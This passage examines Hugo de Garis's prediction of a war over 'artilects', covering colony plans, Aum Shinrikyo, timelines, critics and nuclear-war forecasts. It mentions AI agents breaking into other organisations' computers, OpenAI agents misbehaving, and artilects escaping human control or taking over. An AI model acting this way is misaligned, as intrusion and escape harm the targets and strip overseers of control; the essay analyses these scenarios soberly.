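In a reply to a sceptical reader, de Garis wrote that Terrans would rather fight the Cosmists, whom they had at least an even chance of beating, than advanced artilects, to whom they would certainly lose. The few hundred members of his Cosmist colony could threaten the whole Earth only with something like his "nano-plagues", which are swarms of microscopic machines that destroy human brains, or that copy themselves and eat all the plants.

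De Garis expected molecular robots between 2020 and 2030, but nobody has yet built one that can copy itself in the open or assemble whatever its maker wants. The space colony is just as far from being built. In 2026 the only people living off the Earth are the crews of two space stations, who depend on supplies from the ground. De Garis also recognised that the colony would become less likely to stay secret with every year it took to build an artilect, and one mistake in choosing its members could be fatal.

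Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement that expected the end of the world, had similar ambitions, trained scientists and a great deal of money. It tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. Its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people and led the police to break up its leadership. Advances in biology may make biological weapons easier to get, so this assumption could become more realistic. But even a group that can cause a terrible epidemic cannot hold out against armies for long.

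The leading AI companies have far more money than Aum Shinrikyo did, and their AI agents have shown they can break into other organisations' computers. However, the companies need chips, electricity and buildings that a government can seize or cut off. Builders would have weapons comparable to a state's only if a state took their side. The conflict would then be a war between countries, with builders and their opponents living on both sides.

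### Would there be time for the dispute?

De Garis assumed that engineers would need many decades to copy the brain piece by piece. During that time, he expected "partial disasters" caused by machines clever enough to do harm but unable to escape control. He conceded that a few pieces might turn out to be enough, in which case artilects could escape human control "in seconds" and the dispute would become irrelevant.

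Elsewhere in the same draft, he expected much faster progress. Replying to a reader who wanted people to treat artilects as equals, he wrote that an artilect with human intelligence "becomes a genius an hour later" because it thinks a million times faster than a person. This is hard to reconcile with the years of laws, embargoes and arming he described. If an hour is enough, all of that would have to happen before any machine reached the human level.

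Builders have departed from the path he expected by training networks on human writing without first working out how the brain functions. Their models improved so fast in 2026 that decades of slow progress near the human level now look unlikely. A shorter slow period, perhaps of several years, is still possible because machines remain much less reliable on long tasks. That would leave time for partial disasters and angry politics, but hardly enough for every country to adopt a ban and the ban's opponents to settle an asteroid.

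The assumption that bans come first also looks weaker. No country appears to limit how capable machines may be, although they already match experts in some fields. The 2008 version doesn't require a ban, but in it the Terrans capture a world government, and there is no sign of such a government.

Some of his other expectations have held up well. In 2001 he predicted a growing rivalry between the United States and China that would keep both investing in intelligent machines. He expected machines to misbehave before they were powerful enough to take over, and OpenAI's agents did. He also guessed that most people would lean towards caution, as American polls now suggest. These successes make a bitter political dispute seem more likely, but they do much less to show how the losing side would get an army.

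### What the critics said

De Garis printed several objections in his draft. One reader told him that he exaggerated the risk of war and that people had never felt any need to exterminate apes. De Garis called this naive, because Terran leaders might hope for the best but would plan for the worst. Another reader expected people and machines to merge so gradually that the difference would stop mattering. De Garis replied that he could see only "distrust, hatred, and in the longer term, war", which restates his prediction without giving a new reason for it.

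Christianity Today's *Human Nature on Trial* (2006) compared the published book to the premise of a summer science-fiction film but took its subject seriously. The columnist wrote that if people who hope to give humans superhuman powers were even half right, the consequences would dwarf the dispute over stem cells.

Chris Malcolm, a roboticist at the University of Edinburgh, rejected the idea that machines could replace people as the dominant form of life. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, Malcolm (2000) was surprised that so many well-educated people took such ideas seriously, and set out to explain why they were "silly". He was writing about a takeover by machines rather than a war between people. If he is right, the Terrans have nothing to fear and de Garis's war would be pointless. It could still happen, though, because people can fight over a danger that does not exist, as the invasion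 of Iraq showed.

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, is closer to an ally of de Garis than a critic. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he warned that robots would become far more intelligent than people and might treat people as people treat animals. He thought machines could be as intelligent as humans by 2007, and called for an international treaty to stop such machines from spreading. He later expected everyone to become a cyborg. If that happened, no Terrans would be left to start a war, but de Garis thought people would never all convert at the same pace.

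Before Warwick gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures for children in 2000, the committee of Britain's oldest AI society protested publicly. The committee complained that he had often claimed robots would enslave people, and that AI researchers had let such opinions go unchallenged for too long (*Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Times Higher Education).

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a different kind of criticism in *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008), arguing that popular books on AI follow the pattern of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. In both, people feel alienated from the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in it. In the AI books, machines and uploaded minds replace angels. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) takes most of its examples from Moravec and the inventor Ray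 Kurzweil but counts de Garis among the authors who support them. Geraci also credits these authors with intellectual honesty about their spiritual claims. De Garis stated his openly, describing Cosmism as a religion for scientists and artilects as gods.

The comparison fits de Garis's hopes for artilects better than it fits the war he predicted. In the old texts, God defeats evil and rescues the faithful. De Garis promised ordinary people no rescue, and each of his camps regards the other as monstrous. But a final battle before a new age is a familiar story, which may help explain why he found the war so convincing despite his thin argument for it.

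In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci notes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. This is a good reason to ask for strong evidence, but it cannot settle the question, since nobody would be left to record a prophecy of extinction that came true. Geraci acknowledges that Moravec and Kurzweil point to real technical progress. A forecast can resemble a religious story and still be correct, so one has to check the evidence for the war separately.

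### A war between nuclear powers

A war between great powers could kill billions with far fewer steps. These countries already have nuclear weapons and disagree about matters such as Taiwan. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. They estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan. Other researchers doubt that so much smoke would rise high enough to stay in the air for years, so the toll might be much lower.

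A war could kill billions without the advanced weapons that de Garis envisions for the late twenty-first century. The world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000.

AI could contribute to such a war if, for example, a government attacked because it feared a rival's future machine, or a false warning from an automated system left leaders only minutes to decide. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a scenario published by the US Marine Corps University as a planning exercise rather than a forecast, describes an "AI Cold War" between democracies and authoritarian states around 2028 to 2030, in which both prosperity and preparations for war grow quickly. Both sides in that scenario want the machines, whereas de Garis's camps fight over whether the machines should exist.

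In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, about disasters that would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave an 8 percent chance that nuclear weapons would cause such a disaster before 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4 percent. For a disaster caused by AI, the figures were 12 and 2 percent. In a survey the institute published in 2024, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, while superforecasters gave 1 percent.

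Stephen Clare, a researcher on great-power conflict, estimated in 2022 that the chance of a direct war between great powers this century was about 45 percent. He put the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at around 10 percent, and the chance of a war that caused human extinction at about 1 percent. These are informed guesses made before the AI incidents of 2026.

An artilect war fought with nuclear weapons would be one of the disasters these forecasters were asked about, so it cannot be more likely than all nuclear disasters together. If their estimate of 4 to 8 percent is right, de Garis's nuclear war is less likely than that, and probably far less likely, because most of the ways a nuclear war might start have nothing to do with Cosmists and Terrans. The possibility of a war fought with engineered diseases or weapons not yet invented would raise the probability somewhat.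 Calling the war "almost certain" would require strong evidence that builders and their opponents are becoming two armed camps, but in 2026 they are mostly suing, lobbying and voting against each other.
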